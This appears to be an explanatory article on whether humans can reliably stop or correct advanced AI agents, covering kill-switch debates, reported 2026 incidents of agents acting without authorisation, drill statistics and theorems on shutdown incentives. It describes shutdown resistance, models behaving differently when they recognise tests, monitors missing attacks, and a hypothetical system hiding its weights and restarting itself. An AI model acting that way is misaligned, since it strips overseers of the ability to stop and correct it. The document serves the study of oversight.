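# Proposals for an international study of whether humans can reliably override advanced AI

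## Human override and the proposal to study it internationally

Human override of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to stop or correct an AI system when it does something they do not want. Several scientists, campaign groups and international bodies want countries to study together whether people could stop an advanced system that did something dangerous, and how anyone could know beforehand. Comparing their proposals requires care because the field uses its terms loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025) observe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that writers on AI safety constantly appeal to "oversight" and "control", although the meaning of both words remains unclear or disputed.

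### Stopping, replacing and correcting

An override mechanism is any arrangement by which people can stop an AI system, replace its actions with safe ones, or correct it while it runs. The simplest example of stopping is the emergency stop on a factory floor, which Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) as a single big switch for all the machines. A mechanism that only halts a system is an off switch, also called a kill switch in the press and some bills. A driver who takes the wheel from an automated car replaces the software's steering with her own while the car keeps moving. Correcting a system leaves even more of it in place. When someone turns down a thermostat, for example, the heating keeps working towards a new target.

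Stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous, as John McDermid, a safety engineer, explains in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). A stock market's computers can suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, and the halt does little damage. McDermid calls this an automated off switch. But a self-driving car at speed may have to keep operating for some tens of seconds while it slows down and pulls over, and a ship may have to sail for days to reach port. McDermid calls the safe stopping place a minimum risk state. An AI system that runs part of a hospital presumably has one too, and cutting the power at a random moment is unlikely to reach it.

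McDermid argues that whether people can override a machine can be judged beforehand by asking if they will have the time, the skill, and knowledge from a source other than the machine. A judge who receives a recommended sentence from software can check it against case law, but an operator who knows only what the system displays will probably end up clicking "OK". Where people lack the time, knowledge or skill, somebody has to establish before the system goes into service that it will shut itself down, or reach its safe state, when it should. McDermid regards most of this as classical engineering, made harder by systems that learn while they operate. None of his examples involves a machine that works against its own shutdown, a possibility that accounts for much of the present worry.

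Feasibility means whether an override mechanism would work reliably enough, fast enough and at an acceptable cost under stated conditions. A yes-or-no answer means little without those conditions, because a switch that stops a system in one data centre may not stop a copy running elsewhere.

### Agents, control and containment

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent asked to repair a program may open files, run code, send messages and pass parts of the work to other agents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as new ones appear.

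An agent also has separate parts. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* (2026), Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares an agent to a stage play. The language model is the actor, and the stage and script are the "harness", a short program that gives the model its memory and tools. If an operator cuts off one model, the harness can call another company's model and continue the task. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

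That claim seems too strong for most cases. A harness needs an account, money or a machine of its own to reach a replacement model, and defenders can target any of these. This objection is weaker where anyone can download a capable model and run it privately. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put such openly released models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

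By the definition of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, people have lost control of an autonomous system if they cannot reliably steer it, limit what it does or shut it down. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* presents this as a practical threshold, well short of a science-fiction catastrophe. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, gives a hypothetical example. A military operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but another agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The operator no longer controls the shipments, though the software need not have intended this, which is a good reason to define control by what people can still make happen.

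An override mechanism is something people build and operate, whereas corrigibility is a property of the AI system itself. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down without interfering. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that hinders its own shutdown or that of another system. The term refers only to behaviour, so a program that disables a shutdown script while finishing a task has resisted shutdown, whether or not it has anything resembling a wish to survive. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

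Containment means keeping an AI system inside a computing environment it cannot leave or act outside. Containment and off switches depend on each other. As long as containment holds, the people in charge know which machines to turn off.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

During the summer of 2026, agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their operators intended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake during evaluations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, reported that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions online. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review ranks failures by severity, from an incorrect recommendation, through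 an unauthorised action and a failed intervention, to a system that no one can bring back under control. It places the recently disclosed incidents among the less severe. That is a fair assessment of the episodes it discusses, since people did contain the agents, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with more capable ones.

### The September debate on off switches

By September the general press was covering the argument. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then told the BBC that most major AI laboratories can already "pull the plug" on their systems. According to Business Standard's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), he added that governments might have to make shutdown switches mandatory and let third parties verify them.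 A bill before the US Congress would require developers to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, and California's governor ordered an inquiry.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the AFP news agency that a kill switch is the ability to interrupt an agent's action while it is under way (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). He said whoever deployed the agent can do this by cutting off its computing power. He considers this harder if the agent has acted beyond its original environment, for instance by spreading a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would then have to interrupt every copy at once, device by device.

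Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP that the idea of one button for "AI" is misleading, because no single person controls all the companies, software and services involved. A specific system can be shut down by those who control the machines and services it depends on. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales made a similar distinction between a centralised system, which its operator can stop in theory and in practice, and arrangements in which programs have permission to act on other machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that locally "you literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide stop is almost impossible.

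The experts disagreed less than the headlines implied. All of them said that whether humans can reliably override an advanced AI agent depends on who controls the hardware and how far the agent has spread. None of them offered a measurement, such as how often a stop order fails once an agent has handed work to others.

Companies, meanwhile, were already building ways to stop AI systems. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes a procedure at OpenAI in which an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This procedure depends on the monitor, because staff cannot stop behaviour they do not know about. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten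 trials, and the system caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the figures do not give a miss rate for ordinary use. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, and advertises that its stop order holds even against evasion. Outsiders could test vendor claims of this kind.

Nitzberg suggested moving the switch into the chips. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if none came, so an agent would gain nothing by blocking the signal. The Indian Express (2026) points out that such changes could take years. A lost signal would presumably also stop hospitals and banks as well as a rogue agent. Papernot's main objection was that, as institutions come to depend on AI, withdrawing computing power will also halt legitimate work, at a cost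 he called "enormous". Vermeer doubted that a company would use even a trivially simple switch, since a shutdown would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Other critics thought the whole debate was misdirected. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University said that talk of kill switches encourages the idea of a machine with a will of its own and distracts from the more concrete danger of people's growing dependence on these systems. The security researcher Gary McGraw blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a badly engineered test environment, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). He may well be right, but if a leading laboratory can build its containment badly, other people still have reason to want it checked.

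The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and said that people would "always have something to stop them", which assumes that humans can override advanced AI, the point in dispute.

### What "international study" can mean

An "international study" can mean a review of existing evidence, new joint experiments, or shared testing of companies' models. These would cost very different amounts and answer different questions.

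A scientific assessment is a review of existing research by appointed experts, with no new experiments. The UN panel's preliminary report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are both examples. Governments can agree to an assessment fairly easily because it needs no laboratory and no access to a company's systems. But it cannot supply a result that nobody has produced. The UN report's main finding on highly autonomous systems is that reliable methods for keeping control of them are lacking. A second review devoted to override alone might describe that gap in more detail without narrowing it.

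In joint experiments, researchers from several countries would build override mechanisms, test them on AI agents under agreed conditions and publish how often the mechanisms failed. A team might halt an agent halfway through a task, after it had delegated some of the work, and count the processes that kept running. These experiments would show which kinds of mechanism work and where they fail. Researchers could do much of this work with openly available models, but they would need companies' help to test frontier models because only a handful of organisations have trained any.

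Shared testing is narrower. AI safety institutes or other outside bodies would examine a particular company's model and its shutdown procedure, then share their findings. Clark's verifiable switch belongs in this category. So does the question of who verifies that a company's model can be shut down when necessary, which Jason Goldman, one of the experts advising California, raised according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* (2026). The results are specific to the model tested and quickly become outdated, because a regulator can learn little about a new model from its predecessor's pass.

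Most calls for action include override research as one item among several, and no prominent call appears to match this proposal's scope exactly. Casper and colleagues list the ability to intervene while an agent is running as a research priority, in an agenda that also covers child safety, biological weapons and users' mental health. The declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway announced in September calls for international standards, mandatory testing before release, and laws to keep systems that fail control benchmarks off the market.

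The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) insists that nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, unless the means exist to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. The declaration calls for more research on new institutions for governing AI, but not on whether halting would work. One can argue that the condition implies such research, because it is empty until somebody finds out.

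## What a feasibility study would have to establish

A feasibility study would have to replace the question "Can humans override advanced AI?" with narrower ones that specify the system, the people who act, the time they have, the failure rate they can accept and the disruption to anyone who depends on the system. For example, a team could measure how reliably a company's night-shift engineers can halt a programming agent in the company's data centre, along with every task it has passed on, within five minutes and without interrupting the payroll. The engineers might be allowed at most one failure in 1,000 attempts.

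The time limit should depend on how much damage the system can do before the stop takes effect. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm, which Scribner described, may be short enough for an agent that is slowly probing a network. But an agent that can send money abroad in two minutes could complete the transfer before the same procedure stopped it, even if the procedure had worked perfectly in every drill.

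The team would also have to define failure before the first drill. Suppose an agent has divided its work among 100 processes and a stop order ends 98 of them. If one of the remaining two is deleting a hospital's files, the drill has failed, even though an engineer might record a 98% success.

### What counts as a successful stop

According to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Hussein Abbass describes three levels of complexity. He places centralised systems at the first level and decentralised systems, which are much harder to stop completely, at the other two. For testing, it seems workable to divide the decentralised cases by who owns the machines, separating agents that act only on their operator's machines from those that also act on someone else's.

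A centralised system has been stopped when the model's processes have ended and nothing restarts them, which the operator can check directly. But cutting the power to one building may not be enough, because large data centres have backup systems that preserve their work during an outage (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026).

When an agent acts across its operator's other machines, work it started can continue after it stops. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, stopping the agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes more generally between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. For these agents, a successful stop means that no delegated task is still running and no queued instruction will take effect later. Somebody also has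 to list the completed actions that need undoing.

Once an agent acts on machines that belong to other organisations, its operator cannot fully stop it alone. Jason Rebholz, a founder of Evoke Security, advises firms to control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If every firm managed this, the agent might still be running somewhere but have nothing useful to do. A study could count that as a success, but should report it separately from a halt, because the agent could start acting again if a single firm failed to keep it out.

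### Systems that have copied themselves

Copying makes all of this harder. When people must stop every copy, as with Papernot's computer worm, even a small failure rate can leave some copies running. Suppose a system has made 1,000 copies and a stop order fails on each copy independently with a probability of one in 1,000. The chance of stopping them all is about 37%. A 99% chance would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000.

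*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an out-of-control system into two steps. The first is to cut off the infrastructure the system needs, such as data centres, networks or power, which the paper calls containment, using the term more broadly than usual. The second is to remove the system itself before restoring any infrastructure, because otherwise it could resume. For example, a system might split its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among many consumer devices, and leave a small program to monitor the news and restart it at signs that people are lifting the restrictions.

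The scenario is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the computation and delays involved might be excessive. It still shows that a drill has to include the restart, because a team that stopped its clock when the activity stopped would wrongly record a success. The team can measure what share of copies survives on a closed test network, where it can plant a known number, but not on the open internet, where nobody would know how many there had been. Gruetzemacher's one sure remedy is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, and he mentions replacing the networks and computers. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

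### The chain from alarm to recovery

At any level, people have to detect the danger, decide to act, have the authority to act, reach the machines, halt the activity, confirm that it has ended and keep essential services running in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly describe the capacity to intervene as depending on six factors, though they don't specify how these combine. The factors are how well people can locate the process, observe it and isolate it, whether anyone has effective authority, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether independent fallbacks exist.

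A crude estimate of how often an override would work multiplies the success rates of the seven steps, assuming they are independent. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole sequence works about 93% of the time. If detection works only half the time and the other six steps stay at 99%, the figure falls to 47%, and perfecting those six would raise it only to 50%.

Detection may well be that weak. In the test that Scribner reported, Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear consensus on the best warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that runs from isolated incidents at level 2 to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. A study could use this scale to measure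 how early an alarm comes, because an alarm that first sounds at level 5 is nearly useless, even though it is accurate.

People can also detect a danger and let it continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about a month after an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI did not know its own agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

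A study would have to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms as well as how often it misses real problems. If a monitor wrongly flags one session in 10,000, a company that runs a million sessions a day faces 100 needless stops a day, and its staff will probably start letting flagged sessions continue without checking them. McDermid writes in a University of York article that people may also be unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust, and that skills fade when people rarely use them. Drills with fresh, alert volunteers would not reveal either problem.

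A feasibility study would also have to establish what happens if nobody decides. According to Scribner, OpenAI's responders have to pause the activity themselves, but CyberScoop reports that the work will pause automatically if an issue is unresolved. If an engineer sleeps through the alarm, the agent keeps running unless the pause is automatic.

In a large incident, governments would have to make the decision, and researchers at RAND have begun to rehearse it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to work. *Insights from table-top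 exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. So few sessions cannot yield a failure rate, but they could show how long a cabinet takes to agree on what has happened, which a feasibility study would need to establish.

Even when everyone agrees that an AI system should be shut down, they may lack the authority to do it. When a company buys software with AI inside it, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can shut it down, according to IT Brew. A stalled US bill would empower the Department of Homeland Security to shut systems off when necessary, The Indian Express reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who can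 stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A drill should follow the same authorisation rules as normal operations. If the engineers have standing permission during the test but would need a lawyer's approval in practice, the test leaves out the approval step.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that the machines running AI must be found before they can be reached, and that AI already runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats halting as a set of interconnected technical capabilities. It adds that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter less than limits on running it.

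Halting an agent should not depend on its cooperation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model and recommends separating the agent, where possible, from the services that run the model. Gruetzemacher wants any circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected if the breaker fails, which testers can check by deliberately making the breaker fail.

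Confirmation that an override has worked has to come from equipment that the agent cannot alter. Gulf News notes that a dashboard showing no activity can be misleading, because connected services may still be processing earlier instructions.

A successful halt can still end in disaster if something essential stops with it. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but all three melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling. For AI, the loss would more often be commercial. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the sudden withdrawal of a model could disrupt work overnight, and smaller firms may be more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Fallbacks reduce this disruption, although Sienicki and Sienicki note that running extra copies of the hazardous process itself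 makes it harder to stop. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. If so, a good fallback would also make the decision to stop easier.

### How many drills would be enough

Suppose a team runs n independent drills and the override works every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 drills without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 drills are too few to show that.

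Supporting a claim that a switch fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 drills without a failure. At half an hour each, run one after another, they would take 15,000 hours, or about 20 months of continuous testing. Running software tests in parallel would shorten this greatly, but no team could wake an engineer or convene a cabinet 30,000 times. One failure in 300 drills would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the team would need roughly 475 drills in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. These figures, like the others in this section, are illustrations, not measurements of any real switch.

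The formula assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the situations in which people will need the override. A team that repeats one scenario 300 times learns little about the others. Varying the task, the time of day, the staff and the number of delegated processes would make each drill more informative.

A second switch reduces risk much less if both switches can fail from the same cause. If each fails once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But suppose that a tenth of each switch's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause occurs once in 1,000 attempts, and the remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.00108, or one joint failure in 925 attempts, more than ten times the independent rate. If half the failures share a cause, both switches fail together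 about once in 200 attempts, which is half the risk of relying on one switch.

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down a reactor failed to open on an automatic signal. They contained the same badly maintained part, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Two AI off switches could also fail together, for a less visible reason, if the same monitor triggers both or the same stolen password disables both.

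These calculations treat failures as chance events. An agent that works against its own shutdown would look for the conditions under which the switch fails, so the average result from ordinary drills is a poor guide to whether the switch would stop it. A better test is to have skilled people attack the mechanism. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Scribner. Such an exercise finds weaknesses but does not produce a failure rate, and attackers who find nothing may have been less capable than the system that people will later need to stop.

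### Why a clean record may mislead

Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing environments. A model might notice clues that a situation is artificial, such as invented company names or an oddly empty network, and comply with a stop order there but not in real use. This could happen without any plan to deceive, if training rewarded compliance in settings that look like tests. If a model passes 300 drills but recognises 270 of them as drills, only the other 30 are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from about 1% to about 10%. The testers would not usually know which 30 drills the model had failed to recognise.

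One way to keep the model from recognising a drill is to order unannounced stops during real work. The operator would have to accept the interruptions, and would presumably refuse where a failed stop could hurt someone, so drills would be least realistic in the most dangerous settings.

Results can also depend heavily on the software around the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, CyberScoop reports. A team that tested only ChatGPT might therefore hardly ever see the behaviour that an override has to stop in OpenAI's research environment.

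Some results should still apply to later models, because whether a relay cuts the power, or how quickly every server rejects a cancelled password, depends little on which model is running. Other results, such as whether a monitor notices misbehaviour and whether the model interferes with the stop, depend heavily on the model. Reporting the two kinds of result separately would save much repeated work, though even the first kind would need rechecking if a new model were much better at breaking into computers.

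### What a study could certify

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how failures could combine, look for causes that several failures could share, and submit the whole argument to the regulator. McDermid recommends the same approach for autonomous systems, where the argument is called an assurance case and often needs a human regulator's approval.

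This works for aircraft because engineers know a good deal about how valves and wires fail. They could make much of the same argument for the power supply, the network and the staff of an AI data centre. But they have no comparable account of how a trained model fails, so the part of the argument about the model's behaviour would have to rest on tests that may mislead. Gruetzemacher also compares AI circuit breakers to automatic reactor shutdowns, market halts and grid disconnections, but recommends them mainly for accidents. If an AI system resists, he wants officials to escalate deliberately and keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone.

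A study could therefore certify a narrow claim, for example that the regular staff of a named data centre halted a given model and all its delegated tasks within five minutes in all 3,000 of 3,000 varied drills. That result would support a failure rate below about 0.1% under those conditions. The certificate should lapse when the operator replaces the model or gives it new permissions, much as an aircraft maker needs approval for a significant design change. However many drills it ran, the study could not certify that people can override advanced AI in general, or that they could find every copy of an escaped system.

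Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If an agent keeps running after the right person has given a valid stop order, this shows that the mechanism can fail, even if the model recognised the drill as a test or other drills succeeded. Engineers can then start looking for the reason.

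## Whether theory can settle the question in advance

A proof that people will always be able to override advanced AI, or that they never will, would make thousands of drills unnecessary. Researchers have proved theorems that support each conclusion. Each theorem describes a simplified machine, so its relevance depends on how closely a real AI system resembles that machine.

### Does having a goal give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown?

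Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums up the best-known argument that override will be difficult as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch helps it to succeed. The argument does not assume that the machine fears death. Russell thinks the same is true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals favour some of the same intermediate steps.

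*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the argument into a premise and two inferences. The premise is that, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to reach its goal if it preserved itself. The first inference is that agents with such goals are likely to try to preserve themselves, and the second is that they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

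The premise is plausible for one goal at a time, but Thorstad objects that an agent may have many. If a coffee robot also gives weight to its owner's wishes, it loses something by disabling the switch, and what it does depends on the relative weight of its goals. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk must cover situations in which carrying on would cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Extinction would frustrate many goals, including the robot's goal of fetching coffee for people.

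Thorstad's point about extinction matters less for a feasibility study, which would also cover lesser harms, such as an agent deleting a hospital's files. He expects little dispute that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. His point about multiple goals matters more, because it makes the argument depend on which goals training produces.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer the question mathematically in 2023, in work that Thorstad examines. They consider systems that learn a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a score, and assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best performance in training. The system then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state to which it can keep returning. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the scores of those two states produces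 one that favours staying on, provided the system gives enough weight to future rewards. The two functions are equally likely because they differ only in states that never came up in training. More recurring states allow more such swaps, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it or scare children with it. The number of bad options hardly affects whether a decent person walks away. Trained models also apply what they have learnt to similar cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems a good objection to the theorem, but it does not show that models have learnt the right lesson about shutdown. A model trained to finish its tasks may apply that lesson to new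 situations too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. In the game, a robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the human but does not know U.

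If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities. If it does nothing, its payoff is 0, so the best it can do alone is max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a human who knows U and chooses rationally, the human will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The robot's expected payoff is then E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0) because the human removes only the bad outcomes.

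For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring yields an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot gains 4 on average by leaving the switch in place.

Real people sometimes choose wrongly. If the human does so with probability e, the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5. When e reaches 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by disabling the switch.

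The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, the gain from deferring in this example is 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot therefore gains by deferring only if the human's error rate, e, is lower than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure gains just 0.1 by deferring to a perfect human, and loses by deferring to one who errs more than one time in 100. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and loses if the human ever errs.

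Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is then σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value increases, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the first term disappears, leaving only the expected loss from human interference.

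They illustrate this with an automated car driving a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But if AI systems come to judge most matters better than their supervisors do, the same formula puts the supervisors in the toddler's position. An overconfident system would also have a reason to disable its off switch, even if its judgement was worse than its supervisors'. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot facing a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

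Making machines extremely uncertain does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

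| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Under the best policy for both, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

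If either the person or the assistant can tell the other everything it has observed, the one who receives that information can safely make the whole decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited communication channel can make the assistant defer less often than it would with no channel, and that giving the person more information can also make it defer less often. People who supervise a fast agent will nearly always have a limited channel, because they cannot read everything it does.

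All these versions assume that the robot's goal is to benefit the human, that asking takes no time or effort, and that the two interact only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game is useful for designing a machine that defers, but it doesn't show whether a trained model will defer.

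### Learning from interruptions

A robot with no initial reason to avoid shutdown might learn one from experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, somebody has to shut it down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its owners would rather have the boxes brought in. It could learn to disable its shutdown button in the same way.

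Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run, so that it ends up acting as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning algorithm. They compare two algorithms that keep a running estimate of the long-term value of each action. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available at the next step, even if a human forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so each forced stop lowers the estimated value of the action that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong remove this bias with a small change to Sarsa that replaces the forced action in the update with one the agent would have chosen.

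The proof has demanding assumptions. The number of situations must be finite, each must be reachable from every other, and the agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. Some attempts at interruption must therefore fail at random, though the chance of success can rise towards 100% over time. The bias disappears only in the limit of infinite time, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes to become small.

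In a world where every situation can be reached from every other, no mistake is irreversible, but people most need an override for irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in worlds where mistakes can be permanent, but no real computer could run that agent. They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are easy to make safely interruptible. Developers train many language-model agents with methods from this family.

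The result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A language model could read about its off switch in a company's documentation and work out that shutdown would end its task, even if nobody had ever interrupted it.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines it as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out trivial solutions, such as an agent that does nothing.

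Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. For example, an agent might value staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If there is a 50% chance of a press when it leaves the button alone, it gets 7 on average. Cutting the chance to 10% raises that average to 9.4, and increasing the chance to 90% lowers it to 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If it valued shutting down more than staying on, it would try to cause one.

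The proof assumes that the agent's preferences meet several conditions, but it doesn't require any such numbers. One condition is that the agent always prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Another is that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third shows that a patient agent, meaning one that gives a lot of weight to later outcomes, will give up something it values now to control the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. This creates a trade-off, because an agent needs patience to be much use on a long project.

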